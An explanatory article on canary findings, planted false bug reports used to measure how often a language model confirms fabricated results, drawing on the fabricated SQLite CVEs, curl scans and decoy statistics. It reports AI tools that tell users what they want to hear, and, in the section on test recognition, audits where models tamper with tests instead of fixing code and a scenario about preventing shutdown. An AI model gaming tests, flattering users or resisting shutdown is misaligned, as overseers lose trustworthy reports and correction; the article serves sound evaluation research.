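# Canary Findings in Language-Model Triage: Measuring How Often a Model Confirms Fabricated Results

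## What a canary finding is and why model triage needs one

A canary finding is a false claim that someone deliberately plants, unmarked, among the findings a language model is about to triage. A finding is any claim submitted for checking, such as "this function has a buffer overflow" or "this citation does not exist", and triage means sorting findings into real and false ones before anybody acts on them. The name comes from the canaries that coal miners took underground to warn them of gas. If the model confirms a canary finding, the people running the triage learn that it sometimes confirms false claims, and if they plant enough of them they can measure how often.

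Suppose a maintainer of the database engine SQLite has 200 unchecked bug reports. One describes an integer overflow that corrupts memory when a query has more aggregate terms than there are columns available. That flaw is real. It appears in Positive Technologies' *PT-2025-29558* (2025), a vulnerability record that credits the discovery to Big Sleep, an AI agent from Google. Another report places a memory error in a function named exprComputeOperands() in SQLite 3.41.0. That one is false, because version 3.41.0 has no such function. The maintainer does not know any of this yet. She writes 20 more false reports in the same manner, adds 10 descriptions of flaws that she knows to be genuine, shuffles everything together and asks a language model to confirm, reject or leave undecided each of the 230. (The batch is imaginary, although both of the reports just described exist.)

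A triage batch might contain 20 invented reports and 10 genuine ones. The invented reports are canary findings, or canaries. The genuine reports are positive controls, which test whether the model can still confirm real findings. Without them, a model that rejected everything would look perfect because it confirmed no canaries. If the model confirms 4 of the 20 canaries, its canary confirmation rate is 4/20, or 20%.

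Now set the planted items aside and imagine that somebody knows the truth about the other 200. With made-up figures, and a model that leaves nothing undecided, the result might look like this:

| | Finding is true | Finding is false |
|---|---|---|
| Model confirms | 27 | 34 |
| Model rejects | 3 | 136 |

Prevalence is the share of candidate findings that are true, here 30 of 200, or 15%. Sensitivity is the share of true findings that the model confirms, here 27 of 30, or 90%. Specificity is the share of false findings that the model rejects, here 136 of 170, or 80%. The false-confirmation rate is the share of false findings that the model confirms, here 34 of 170, or 20%. It equals one minus specificity as long as every verdict is a yes or a no. Precision is the share of confirmed findings that are true, here 27 of 61, or 44%.

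A model that is right about 90% of true findings and 80% of false ones has thus produced a list that is mostly wrong. This happens because false findings outnumber true ones almost six to one, so a modest error rate among them yields more entries than a high success rate among the true ones. In general:

precision = (sensitivity × prevalence) ÷ (sensitivity × prevalence + false-confirmation rate × (1 − prevalence))

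The same model's precision would be 82% if half the candidates were true, but about 8% if one in fifty were.

### Why the confirmed list cannot show its own error rate

The maintainer sees only 61 confirmed findings and 139 rejected ones, not the columns of that table. A better model working on a batch with more true findings could also have confirmed 61, 58 of them true, and the two lists would have the same length and the same labels. The "confirmed" label doesn't help her tell which kind of list she has, because it comes from the model whose reliability is in question.

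In May 2026, Anthropic's model Mythos scanned 178,000 lines of code in curl, a file transfer tool that runs on billions of devices, and flagged five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. Human researchers found that four of the five were false positives or had no security impact, according to CyberScoop's *AI might cut false positives, but it won’t stop the slop*. Five findings are too few to estimate an error rate, but nobody could have told from the list alone which one was a real vulnerability.

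People can measure precision directly by checking the confirmed findings, or a random sample of them, by hand, but this takes the labour that the model was supposed to save. *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (2026), the slides for an October talk by curl's lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, quotes the company Contrast Security on a scan of one large business application. The scan cost $315 in fees and returned 3,560 findings. At thirty minutes of an engineer's time per finding, review came to $128,000. Such costs make it tempting to have a model sort the findings too. In February 2026, HackerOne, a platform through which companies pay outsiders for bug reports, released new AI tools for the people who run such programmes (Axios, *AI agents spam the volunteers securing open-source software*, 2026).

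Canaries take less work to score than other findings because the maintainer already knows they are false. They supply a small part of the data in the table's right-hand column, which covers false findings. How well a 20% confirmation rate on canaries predicts the rate on the 170 unplanted false findings depends on how similar the two groups are.

The model's errors may also lean towards "yes". According to CyberScoop, AI bug-hunting tools tend to give users what they ask for even when it is not there. Grant Bourzikas, chief security officer at the internet company Cloudflare, called this a reasonable bias for an exploratory tool but "a ruinous one for a triage queue". He was writing about tools that search for bugs, and a model that judges other people's reports might behave differently. A judging model's tendency to confirm false findings is called over-confirmation, and experimenters have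 measured it separately.

Overall accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are right, is a poor substitute. In the table, the model gets 163 of 200 right, or 81.5%. A program that rejected every report would get 170 right, or 85%, but would miss every real flaw. When true findings are rare, accuracy depends almost entirely on how well the model handles false ones. In a batch where 95% of the findings are true, a model that confirms everything is 95% accurate, even though it would also confirm every canary.

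### The invented SQLite vulnerabilities of July 2026

This matters because fabricated findings also turn up outside tests. In the last week of July 2026, dozens of them entered the public record. Security teams track known flaws by CVE number, which the US non-profit MITRE or another authorised body assigns. A new GitHub account had published 55 advisories, many of them about SQLite, and they had received CVE numbers. The US National Vulnerability Database then listed several as critical.

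*SQLite Critical CVEs or LLM Slopes* (Berger, 2026), from the security company JFrog, examines six of the SQLite entries, which had severity scores between 7.5 and 9.8 out of 10. JFrog's researchers compared each description with SQLite's source code, compiled the official releases in isolated containers, and ran the attack inputs from the advisories with AddressSanitizer, a tool that detects memory errors. None of the six inputs triggered a memory error. Two failed as malformed JSON, and another was not valid SQL.

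The fabrications were plausible because they were specific. One example is the exprComputeOperands() report from the batch above. SQLite's developers added that function in mid-2025, well after the version in the advisory. Another advisory credited a fix to version 3.51.3, but the source file is identical in 3.51.2 and 3.51.3. Elsewhere the advisory's author cited lines 3555 and 3575 of a file with 2,706 lines.

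The evidence for these six is very strong, because anyone can repeat the comparison against public code. Berger counts 54 fabrications and one real bug among the 55 advisories, but describes the tests for only these six. Other people's observations are consistent with the larger number. SQLite's author, Richard Hipp (2026), wrote in *Fake CVEs against SQLite* that a random sampling had found no valid entries. Oracle engineer Alan Coopersmith (2026) wrote in *Rejected CVE reports against SQLite, libraw, ESP32-audioI2S* that on 31 July MITRE seemed to have rejected all of them. It is less certain that a language model wrote the advisories. Berger's direct evidence for this is the output of GPTZero, an AI-text detector.

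In the meantime, people had to deal with the entries. The software company Red Hat first gave the exprComputeOperands() entry the maximum score of 10.0, and a day later Berger saw that it had dropped to 7.6. For another of the six, Red Hat now states in *CVE-2026-51296* that the flaw does not affect its products and that SQLite has confirmed it as fictitious. For a neighbouring entry, Nair (2026) opened a high-priority ticket for the Fedora operating system, *CVE-2026-51298 sqlite*, which was closed as "not a bug" less than five hours later.

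Nobody in this chain had to reproduce the bug before passing on the report. Coopersmith said that MITRE and most organizations that number flaws in other people's software work "on the honor system", often without the money or equipment to verify what they receive. Berger warns that an AI agent that later acts on the report may search for the vulnerable function and write a patch for code that does not exist.

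The Linux company SUSE told Hipp that it had run many of the entries through Anthropic's Claude, which labelled them "fabricated". This is encouraging but weak evidence that Claude can tell real bugs from fabricated ones. A program that rejected everything would have been right on 54 of the 55 advisories that Berger counted, an accuracy of 98%, but would have discarded the one real bug. Including known real bugs in the batch as positive controls would have shown whether Claude would also have rejected real ones.

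### How the quality of AI-written reports has changed

The SQLite episode is not typical of AI-written reports in 2026. The curl project closed its bug bounty, which paid for reports of security flaws, on 1 February because of junk submissions, but by April its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, was describing the opposite problem. His blog post *High-Quality Chaos* (daniel.haxx.se, 2026) reported about twice as many submissions as in 2025, with 15 to 16% confirmed as vulnerabilities, a rate at or above that of 2024. People from 27 other projects told him they saw the same trend, in a poll he called unscientific. In a later post, *ignore the slop*, he described made-up reports as "practically gone" since the spring, and his October slides still show a low rate. The Internet Security Research Group, the non-profit behind the Let's Encrypt certificate service, similarly wrote in *Vulnerabilities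 and Best Practices in an LLM World* (2026) that reports were mostly worthless in 2025 but now probably point to a real bug, though they still often get its severity or exploitability wrong.

SQLite received both kinds. Vivian Voss writes on a personal blog that the developers faced a rush of AI-assisted bug reports after version 3.53.0 came out in April 2026, and that one of the patch releases that followed mostly fixed bugs that AI had found.

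Other recipients had a worse year. In March, the month when curl's reports became good, submissions to the bounty platform Bugcrowd more than quadrupled over three weeks, and most were false positives or low in quality, according to Computing's *Bug bounty platforms battle rise in AI-slop reports*. Markovic (2026), in *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty*, reported that on 1 October Google stopped accepting reports of product vulnerabilities through its bounty for open-source software and said that the "vast majority" of automated submissions were not valid. It is not clear why the sources differ so much, but rewards and differing ideas of what counts as valid may play a part.

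Prevalence depends on what the finding claims, which matters a good deal for anyone planting canaries. In November 2026 Anthropic's OSS Scanner, a service that searches open-source projects for security flaws, sent curl 45 claimed vulnerabilities. The curl project confirmed 5, classed 36 as ordinary bugs and 3 as not bugs, and found 1 completely wrong, according to daniel.haxx.se's *curl on OSS-Scanner*. The prevalence in that batch was therefore 41 of 45 (91%) if the finding is "this is a bug", but 5 of 45 (11%) if it is "this is a vulnerability". The Mythos scan had gone wrong in a similar way. Three of its four errors were shortcomings that curl's documentation already described, and the fourth was an ordinary bug, daniel.haxx.se explains. In June a week's review by the security firm Trail of Bits produced 22 issues. When Stenberg (2026) wrote about the review in *Daniel's week, June 12,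 2026*, curl was treating one of them as a confirmed vulnerability.

A maintainer cannot rely on last year's error rate or another project's. She also has to decide what counts as a false finding before she writes any canaries. Canaries modelled on the SQLite fabrications, with functions that do not exist, would test for an error that was rare in the OSS Scanner's batch. They would not test for the common error there, which was mistaking a real bug for a security hole.

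### Other things called canaries

The word "canary" has four other uses that could be confused with this one. A canary can be a secret string, such as a fake password, that raises an alarm when an intruder tries it. The newsletter tl;dr sec lists a free tool from the company Tracebit that places canary cloud credentials in software build systems. In tests of hacking ability, a canary can be a flag, a random string on a server that only a working exploit can read. It can also be a unique marker string that makers of language-model benchmarks put in their files, so that developers can exclude the files from training data and others can look for signs that they didn't. The fourth use is for bait code, which looks vulnerable and attracts invented bug reports. Bait code catches whoever writes a bad report, whereas a canary finding tests whoever judges it. One example of bait code is Honeyslop,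 which the security researcher Gadi Evron released in May 2026. Openflows' *Honeyslop* describes it as a way to detect hallucinated reports.

Canary findings in this last sense seem to have no founding paper and no standard. Anyone using them has to assemble the method from work on decoys, test items with known answers, and the calibration of model judges, plus a few working systems that plant bad items on purpose. Some of the guidance drawn from that work is backed by measurement and some by mathematics, but a fair amount is only advice.

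## How canaries are made and planted, and what tests of human inspectors teach

To plant a canary, the tester writes a false finding in the same form as the real ones, proves it false without relying on a model, and removes anything that reveals where it came from. The tester then inserts the canary at a random place in the batch and stores the answer key where the model cannot read it. After the model returns its verdicts, the tester scores them and retires the canaries. This procedure is a recommendation, and most of the evidence for its steps comes from tests of people in airports, hospitals and crime laboratories, which also slip test items into real work.

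### Four ways to write a false finding

Suppose the batch concerns an image viewer written in C. One real finding is that load_caption() copies a caption into a 128-byte buffer without checking its length, so a long caption overflows the buffer. The maintainer wants false findings that resemble it. A neighbouring function, load_palette(), handles its input correctly. It reads a colour count from the file, rejects any count above 256, and copies that many colours into a 256-colour array.

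| Way of making the canary | What the canary claims | Why it is false |
|---|---|---|
| Invent a function or event | load_subtitle() copies a subtitle into a 128-byte buffer without checking its length | The program has no load_subtitle() |
| Alter a true finding | load_palette() copies colours into its array without checking the count | The function rejects any count above 256 |
| Reuse a refuted real finding | A palette with no colours makes load_palette() read outside its array (a user reported this last year) | The function stops before reading anything if the count is zero |
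| Attach a wrong conclusion to true data | load_palette() fails to release 768 bytes of memory if the file ends early, so an attacker can run code by sending a damaged file | The leak is real, but it only wastes memory until the program closes |

A canary that cites an invented function is the easiest kind to write and to disprove, because a text search shows that the function doesn't exist. It is also the easiest kind for a model that can search the code to refute, so it mainly tests whether the model searches. A model that sees only the text of the report can't tell whether load_subtitle() exists, so "undecided" would be the right answer. The maintainer should therefore plant only canaries that the model could refute with the material it has.

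An altered finding keeps the wording and level of detail of a real one, so the model has to read the code to reject it. The original should stay out of the batch, because two findings with nearly the same wording would stand out. The alteration also has to make the finding false. If the maintainer changes only the line number in the load_caption() report, the overflow is still there, and a model that confirms the finding is arguably correct.

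Refuted findings make the most natural canaries, because somebody once believed them. But there may be few of them, and their refutations may be public. The fabricated SQLite advisories, for example, would make poor canaries now, because a model that looks up their CVE numbers can find that they are fictitious.

A canary with true facts but a wrong conclusion tests the model's reasoning, because checking the facts won't expose the error. This is the closest match to the common error in the OSS Scanner's batch for curl, where most of the claimed vulnerabilities were ordinary bugs. The conclusion has to be specific enough to be false, such as "an attacker can run code". If the canary said only that the leak was "a security problem", an expert could reasonably agree, since an attacker might exhaust the memory of a server that runs the viewer all day.

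Canaries made by several methods cover more kinds of error than canaries made by any one method. The maintainer can also grade canaries by difficulty. The Kitchen Loop, an automated software pipeline, grades them in four tiers.

### Proving that a canary is false

A claim that nobody has confirmed may still be true. The check should rest on source code, a test run or a reliable record, because a second model may make the same mistakes as the first. If the viewer stores its colour count in two bytes, there are only 65,536 possible counts, and the maintainer can try all of them with a memory-error detector running. That is much stronger evidence than running one attack input and seeing nothing happen. She also has to check the exact version the model will see, because a function missing from one version may exist in a later one, as exprComputeOperands() does in SQLite.

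Some canaries may turn out to be true anyway. If a share *q* of them are true, then on average:

measured confirmation rate = *q* × sensitivity + (1 − *q*) × confirmation rate on the truly false canaries

Canaries that turn out to be true findings distort the measured confirmation rate most when the model rarely confirms false ones. Suppose that one canary in 20 is true, and that a model with 90% sensitivity confirms these mislabelled canaries as often as other true findings. If the model confirms 20% of false canaries, the measured rate is 23.5%, which is slightly too high. If it confirms just 1% of them, the measured rate is about 5.5%, more than five times too high.

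The maintainer should reread every confirmed canary before counting it against the model. She should also recheck some rejected ones, because if she corrects only the confirmed canaries, every correction will favour the model. If a canary turns out to describe a real bug, the bug is worth fixing.

### Concealment in airports and crime laboratories

A canary also has to look like the findings around it. Many airports face this problem with threat image projection, a system that inserts pre-recorded X-ray images of guns, knives and bombs into the images of passengers' bags. The system records how many of these fictional threats each security screener detects. An EU regulation requires screeners at many airports to retrain and pass a test before they return to work if they fall below a minimum. In model triage, a projected gun would be a positive control rather than a canary, but both have to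 look real.

The fake threats projected into X-ray images of baggage often look unrealistic. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, interviewed nine screeners about what made the images look artificial. They then drew 600 projected images from 14 machines at a European airport and had 51 other screeners rate them, with at least 12 ratings per image. The screeners judged 34% of the images unrealistic. Some had visible flaws, such as a threat that seemed to pass through the heel of a shoe. Others showed an unlikely situation, such as a gun on top of a small purse, where no attacker would hide it.

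Screeners found fault with 65% of the images that showed the threat among loose items in a tray, but only 8% of those that showed it inside a bag. Bag images with more clutter and more overlapping objects also looked more realistic. A canary may similarly be easier to hide in a long, detailed report than in one bare sentence, although this is an inference from X-ray images.

Screeners at this airport detected 88% of the projected threats. Riz à Porta and colleagues think this probably overstates how many real threats they would catch, because unrealistic images are generally easier to spot. Unrealistic canaries would similarly make the canary confirmation rate too low, because a model would reject them for looking planted. The projected threats are still useful for comparing screeners, since those who do well on them also do well on a separate certification test. Imperfect canaries might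 likewise show which of two models wrongly confirms findings more often, provided neither is better at spotting planted items.

Crime laboratories have shown that tests can be hidden well from the people taking them. In an ordinary proficiency test, examiners know they are being tested and may take extra care, whereas in a blind test the sample arrives as normal casework. The Houston Forensic Science Center in Texas submitted 973 blind samples to its own analysts from 2015 to 2018. The staff who made the samples first studied how evidence normally reached each department. By the laboratory's account, analysts completed 901 samples and identified 51 as tests, or about one in twenty. The true figure could be higher, because analysts may have suspected other samples without reporting it.

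The equivalent work for canaries is mostly clerical. Real and planted findings should have the same headings, similar lengths and the same style of identifier, and dates and file names need attention too. If a model has rewritten the canaries into a standard format, the same model should rewrite the real findings, or its style will distinguish the canaries.

### When a model recognises a test

Language models can also notice that a situation is staged. The best measurement of this comes from audit transcripts, which record a model's behaviour in made-up situations, rather than from canary findings. Anthropic's tool Petri produces these transcripts by having one model, the auditor, invent a situation and converse with the model under test. Models sometimes recognise these situations as tests, and *Petri 2.0* (January 2026) added countermeasures.

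Two months later, *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources* (Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger, 2026) introduced the realism win rate. A judge model reads two transcripts, one from an audit and one from real use, and picks the more realistic one. The realism win rate is the share of pairs in which the judge picks the audit. A judge that could only guess would pick the audit about half the time, so a rate of 50% would mean that it couldn't tell the two kinds apart.

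The main experiment consisted of 50 audits for reward hacking, which here means tampering with a test instead of fixing the code. In each audit, the auditor asked a model to repair a program, told it not to change the tests, and included a test that no repair could pass. The judge compared the transcripts with 25 records of the first author's coding sessions. The realism win rate was 4.6% when the auditor had to invent everything. It rose to 32.8% when the auditor could use real instructions, tool descriptions and code, which means the judge still identified the audit in about two out of three pairs.

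In its written reasoning, the judge called the audits "too clean" much less often when they used real material, which may explain why borrowing helped. This favours making canaries by altering true findings or reusing refuted ones over writing them from scratch.

Some situations looked staged however good the material was. In one audit, a model learned that it was about to be shut down and had a chance to prevent it. Adding real material alone left the audit's realism win rate against a broader mix of real conversations near zero. Rewriting the scenario raised the rate to 15.0%, and doing both raised it to 19.3%. The judge also tended to mistake genuine conversations for tests if they contained harmful requests. A report of a spectacular flaw may arouse the same suspicion, whether it is a canary or genuine.

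It is less clear how much recognition changes behaviour. In the reward-hacking audits, the tested model cheated about as often in the realistic versions as in the others. Kissane and colleagues call this result preliminary and note that models might change their behaviour only when they are almost certain which situation they are in. The comparison sets were also small (25 to 30 transcripts each) and came from a narrow range of uses.

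A maintainer could adapt the measure by giving a judge one canary and one unplanted finding and asking which was planted. Nobody appears to have validated this for canaries. Unlike in the audits, the judge may identify the canary by discovering that it is false, which is what a good triage model should do. To test whether the writing alone is enough to identify canaries, the maintainer can withhold the code and show the judge only the text. If the judge still picks the canary well over half the time, something in the writing reveals which findings were planted. The unplanted findings should include false ones, since a mostly true set might differ from the canaries in other ways.

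### How planted items affect the rest of the batch

Planting items also changes the share of findings that are true. In the SQLite example, the 20 canaries and 10 positive controls raise that share only from 15% to 17%. If the maintainer instead planted 200 canaries and no positive controls, to get a more precise rate, only 30 of 400 findings would be true, or 7.5%.

Human inspectors miss more targets when targets are rare. When researchers cut the share of bags with a target from 50% to 1% in an artificial baggage search, the miss rate quadrupled, according to *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*. The rarity of each type of target matters too. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* reports that in about 200 million trials of the phone game Airport Scanner, players found 92% of the illegal items that appeared more than 1% of the time,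 but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time.

Hospital researchers planted test cases while keeping cancer rare by inserting 50 cases with breast cancer and 50 without into an urban hospital's normal screening work over nine months, according to HealthManagement's *even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases*. The staff missed 30% of the planted cancers. Six radiologists later read all 100 cases in a single session, so half the cases they saw had cancer. Jeremy Wolfe, a psychologist who worked on the study, wrote in Scientific American's *Why We Don't See Lions, Bombs and Breast Cancers* that rarity might explain about half of the misses. He also warned that the study did not measure the hospital's overall performance, because his team had specially chosen the cases. The same warning applies to a canary confirmation rate if the maintainer has picked unusually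 hard or easy canaries.

Inspectors might miss rare targets because they become worse at telling them from harmless items, or because they demand more evidence before saying yes. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications, each between a condition with rare targets (1 to 30% of trials) and one with targets on about half the trials. Rarity greatly increased the evidence people demanded (standardised difference 1.80) but had no clear effect on their ability to tell targets apart (0.13, with a confidence interval that included zero). The 1.80 may be inflated, because small studies tended to report bigger shifts, which can happen when weaker results go unpublished.

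A standard model from signal detection theory shows what a shift in the threshold would do to triage:

sensitivity = Φ(*d*/2 − *c*)

false-confirmation rate = Φ(−*d*/2 − *c*)

Here *d* is the ability to tell true findings from false ones, *c* is the threshold for saying yes, and Φ(*x*) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below *x*. The model in the SQLite example, with 90% sensitivity and a 20% false-confirmation rate, has a *d* of 2.12 and a *c* of −0.22. If planted items made it stricter and raised *c* by 0.5, its sensitivity would fall to 78% and its false-confirmation rate to about 9%, so the canaries would understate the 20% rate it had on the original batch. These numbers come from the formula, not from measurements of a language model.

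Experiments on people show that planted items can change verdicts on unplanted ones. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) asked students to search for a T or an O among similar shapes. In one block of 150 trials, 20% had a target. Another block included 50 extra trials that all had a target, raising the overall share to 40%. On the original kind of trial, participants in the fourth experiment found 68.7% of targets without the extra trials and 74.4% with them.

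In that experiment, 38 of the 81 participants received no feedback, so nothing distinguished the planted trials from the rest. These participants still got better at finding the letter that made up 80% of the planted targets, but not the other letter. In an earlier experiment, participants did not get better at finding a letter that never appeared in the planted trials. Becker and colleagues attribute the effect mainly to a change in how common each target seemed. This is a reason to vary canaries. If all of them described functions that do not exist, a model might start rejecting findings about unfamiliar functions but confirm other fabricated findings as often as before.

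False alarms stayed below 2% throughout the experiment, so we can learn little about them from it. In other studies, they rose when targets were frequent. Wolfe and colleagues tried seven ways to help people find rare targets, and only short bursts of frequent targets with feedback worked, according to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*. The bursts also raised false alarms. False alarms also rose in another simulated baggage search, where 98% of trials had a target, according to an abstract quoted in Schneier on Security's *The Limits of Visual Inspection*. A batch in which nearly everything is true may therefore encourage over-confirmation, at least in people, and too many positive controls would add to this effect.

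Even for people, the direction of the effect depends on the task. Caruso and colleagues describe experiments in which participants sorted items into categories one at a time. Without feedback, they tended to widen a category as its members became rarer, so they said yes more readily. Model triage is more like this sorting than like a search through a crowded image, and the model usually gets no feedback either. If a model behaved like those participants, many canaries would make it confirm more false findings, the opposite of the shift in the worked example.

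It may also show no effect, because a model that judges every finding in a fresh session has no information about how rare the true ones are unless someone provides it. Fresh sessions also prevent the model from comparing findings and picking out the ones that look odd. They cost more because the model has to read the code again each time, and a test that uses them is fair only if the maintainer also triages her real findings in fresh sessions.

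If the model sees the whole batch at once, the maintainer can measure how much the planted items change its verdicts on the other findings. She runs the 200 unplanted findings twice on their own and once with the planted items mixed in, each time in a new session. If the two plain runs disagree on 6 findings and the mixed run differs from the first plain run on 7, the planted items have made little visible difference. If the mixed run differs on 30, she should plant fewer items or use separate sessions. This check is much harder to do with human inspectors because they might remember the first round.

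### The answer key, scoring and retirement

The maintainer should place canaries with a random shuffle, because people who scatter items by hand tend to space them too evenly. The answer key should record each canary's identifier, how the maintainer made it, and the evidence that it is false. If the model is an agent that can open files, the key should be stored on a system the model cannot access. The maintainer should finalize the key before she sees any verdicts, so that if she later reclassifies a canary because its result is embarrassing, the change leaves a trace.

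She needs the key again when the verdicts come back, to remove the canaries from the results before anyone acts on them. Otherwise a confirmed canary could lead to a bug ticket or even a public advisory about a flaw that doesn't exist. Airports prevent this kind of mistake by telling screeners that the threat was fictional as soon as they respond. In model triage, it is better to wait until the whole batch is finished. Caruso and colleagues found that feedback after every trial was associated with larger shifts in people's thresholds, and a model that learned about one canary mid-batch could start looking for others.

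Scoring is simple if the rules are fixed in advance. If the model confirms 4 of 20 canaries and leaves 3 undecided, the rate is 4/20, because the undecided ones stay in the denominator. The maintainer records them separately to distinguish a model that is cautious and leaves canaries undecided from one that correctly rejects them.

Canaries should not be reused in the next batch. Companies that pay people online to label data learned this with gold questions, which have known answers and are mixed in with the real questions to catch careless workers. A company has a limited stock of gold questions, so it reuses them. In 2018, Alessandro Checco, Jo Bates and Gianluca Demartini showed that workers who pooled what they saw through a browser add-on could work out which questions were probably gold. Generating new questions automatically did not reliably stop them.

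A model could recognise an old canary without such cooperation if its software keeps notes between sessions or its developer trains a later version on the transcripts. Changing the function names in an old canary may not be enough, because the model might still recognise the pattern. The maintainer therefore needs new claims and, occasionally, new methods of fabricating them.

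## What the canary confirmation rate estimates

The canary confirmation rate estimates the model's false-confirmation rate on the whole batch. A maintainer usually cares more about precision, the share of confirmed findings that are real and so worth her time. She can get a minimum for precision from the decoy bound, which uses only the canaries, or a best estimate from the prevalence correction, which also uses the positive controls. Both methods rely on exchangeability, meaning the model is as likely to confirm a canary as an unplanted false finding from the same batch.

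Suppose a maintainer triages a new batch and the model leaves nothing undecided. The numbers are made up:

| | Number in the batch | Confirmed | Share confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate findings | 200 | 80 | 40% |
| Canaries | 40 | 6 | 15% |
| Positive controls | 20 | 18 | 90% |

### The decoy bound

If all 200 candidates were false, a model that confirms 15% of false findings would confirm about 0.15 × 200 = 30 of them. If some candidates are true, fewer are false, so there are fewer false confirmations. On average, then, at most about 30 of the 80 confirmed findings are false and at least 50 are true, which puts precision at 62.5% or more. In general:

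precision ≥ 1 − (canary confirmation rate × number of candidates) ÷ number of confirmed candidates

If exchangeability holds and 15% is the right rate, the bound follows by arithmetic, and the maintainer does not need to know the prevalence or the model's sensitivity.

Researchers in proteomics, the large-scale study of proteins, have used this reasoning for about two decades. To identify the proteins in a sample, they cut the proteins into short pieces called peptides and record a mass spectrum of each. Software then searches a database for the peptide whose predicted spectrum fits best. Elias and Gygi (2007) point out in *Target-decoy search strategy for increased confidence in large-scale protein identifications* that most of these programs return a match even if the right peptide is not in the database. Researchers therefore add decoys to the database, which are real sequences reversed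 or shuffled. Any match to a decoy is wrong, so the number of decoy matches indicates how many of the other matches are wrong.

*Assigning Significance to Peptides Identified by Tandem Mass Spectrometry Using Decoy Databases* (Käll, Storey and colleagues, 2008) did this with 34,499 spectra from yeast. Above one score cut-off, there were 3,849 matches to real sequences and 219 to decoys, which gives an estimated error rate of 219/3,849, or 5.7%. The maintainer planted only one canary for every five candidates, so she has to multiply her 6 confirmed canaries by five, and her estimate is 30/80, or 37.5%. *Target-small decoy search strategy for false discovery rate estimation* (Kim, Lee and Park, 2019) tested the same kind of scaling. At an estimated error rate of 1%, its method accepted about 99% of the same matches as a search with a full-sized decoy database.

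He, Fu and colleagues (2015) proved in *A theoretical foundation of the target-decoy search strategy* that the ratio does not underestimate the error rate on average, as long as a wrong match is equally likely to land on a decoy or a real sequence. They also proved that it can fail badly when researchers use it to choose the score cut-off. If every match is wrong, there is an even chance that the best-scoring one is to a real sequence. In that case, a cut-off just below its score produces a list with one entry and no decoys, so the estimated error rate is 0% even though the entry is wrong. They correct for this by adding one to the decoy count.

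A maintainer could make a similar mistake by trying several prompts and keeping the one with the fewest confirmed canaries. Part of that prompt's low count would be luck. She should plant fresh canaries to measure the chosen prompt's rate.

Proteomics also uses entrapment, which is closer to the canary method. Researchers add false sequences without telling the software which ones they are, and use them to check the error rate the software reports. Wen, Freestone and colleagues (2025), in *Assessment of false discovery rate control in tandem mass spectrometry analysis*, reviewed 17 studies that had used entrapment and judged that only three had done the calculation correctly. One common mistake was to divide the planted false matches by all matches and treat the result as the error rate. In the illustration, this would give 6/(80 + 6), or 7%. That figure leaves out any false findings among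 the 80, and the maintainer could lower it by planting fewer canaries. It is a lower bound on the error rate of the combined list, so it can show that a list is bad but not that it is good.

Wen and colleagues also reject the ratio behind the decoy bound, which divides the scaled-up count by the real matches alone (30/80). They were checking software whose claimed error rate covers real and planted matches together, and the ratio leaves out the planted ones. A maintainer removes the canaries before she uses the results, so she wants to know the error rate for the list without them.

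Entrapment has worked well where researchers could check it. Wen and colleagues used a known mixture of 18 proteins, so they could count the errors independently, and two of their estimates were very accurate. They then examined three popular programs for a newer kind of mass spectrometry. At a claimed error rate of 1%, more than 6% of the proteins one program listed for a human sample were false, even by the lower bound.

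### Correcting for true findings

The decoy bound is too pessimistic in the illustration. If all 200 candidates were false, the model would have confirmed about 30, but it confirmed 80. Some of the candidates must be true, and the positive controls help to estimate how many. The share of candidates that the model confirms is a mixture of two rates:

share confirmed = sensitivity × prevalence + false-confirmation rate × (1 − prevalence)

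The maintainer knows everything here except the prevalence. She uses 90% from the positive controls as the sensitivity and 15% from the canaries as the false-confirmation rate, and solves for the rest:

prevalence = (share confirmed − false-confirmation rate) ÷ (sensitivity − false-confirmation rate)

= (0.40 − 0.15) ÷ (0.90 − 0.15) = 1/3

About 67 of the 200 candidates are therefore true and 133 are false. The model confirmed 90% of the true ones, or 60, and 15% of the false ones, or 20. Precision is 60/80, or 75%.

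Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect test. *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* includes the derivation and the case where sensitivity equals the false-confirmation rate, which makes the formula divide by zero. Such a model confirms true and false findings equally often, so its verdicts contain no information about how many are true. The formula can also return a negative prevalence if the model confirms a smaller share of the candidates than of the canaries. This could be due to chance in a small sample, or to canaries that are more convincing than the batch's own false findings.

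A maintainer without positive controls can still improve on the 62.5% estimate. The model rejected 85% of the canaries but only 60% of the candidates. If it rejects false candidates at about the same rate as canaries, at most about 0.60/0.85, or 71%, of the candidates are false. At most about 21 confirmations are then false, so precision is at least about 74%. Käll and colleagues made the same kind of adjustment for the yeast data, using the low-scoring matches to estimate that 86% of all matches to real sequences were wrong. This lowered their estimated error rate from 5.7% to 4.9%.

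The 74% is close to the corrected estimate because precision depends only weakly on sensitivity here. If the true sensitivity were 70% instead of 90%, the estimate would rise from 75% to 80%. The false-confirmation rate matters far more. Near these values, raising it by one percentage point lowers the estimated precision by about two points.

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) applies the Rogan–Gladen correction to language models that grade answers as correct or incorrect, and shows that the raw share marked correct is too high when few answers are correct and too low when most are. With the error rates in the illustration, the switch from too high to too low comes at a prevalence of 60%. The maintainer's prevalence is about 33%, so the 40% of findings that the model confirmed overstates the share that are true.

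The correction works even if the share of true items in the planted set differs from the share in the batch, because the formula uses the two rates separately. When Lee and colleagues simulated such a mismatch, the Rogan–Gladen estimate stayed accurate, while the four other estimates they compared did not. The maintainer can therefore choose how many canaries and positive controls to plant without knowing the prevalence.

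### Sampling error and the number of canaries

The 15% is an imprecise estimate because it comes from only 40 canaries, of which the model confirmed 6. The 95% Wilson interval, a standard range for a proportion measured on a small sample, runs from about 7% to 29%. If the sensitivity is 90%, those two ends correspond to precisions of about 89% and 40%, so the result is compatible with a list that is mostly right or mostly wrong.

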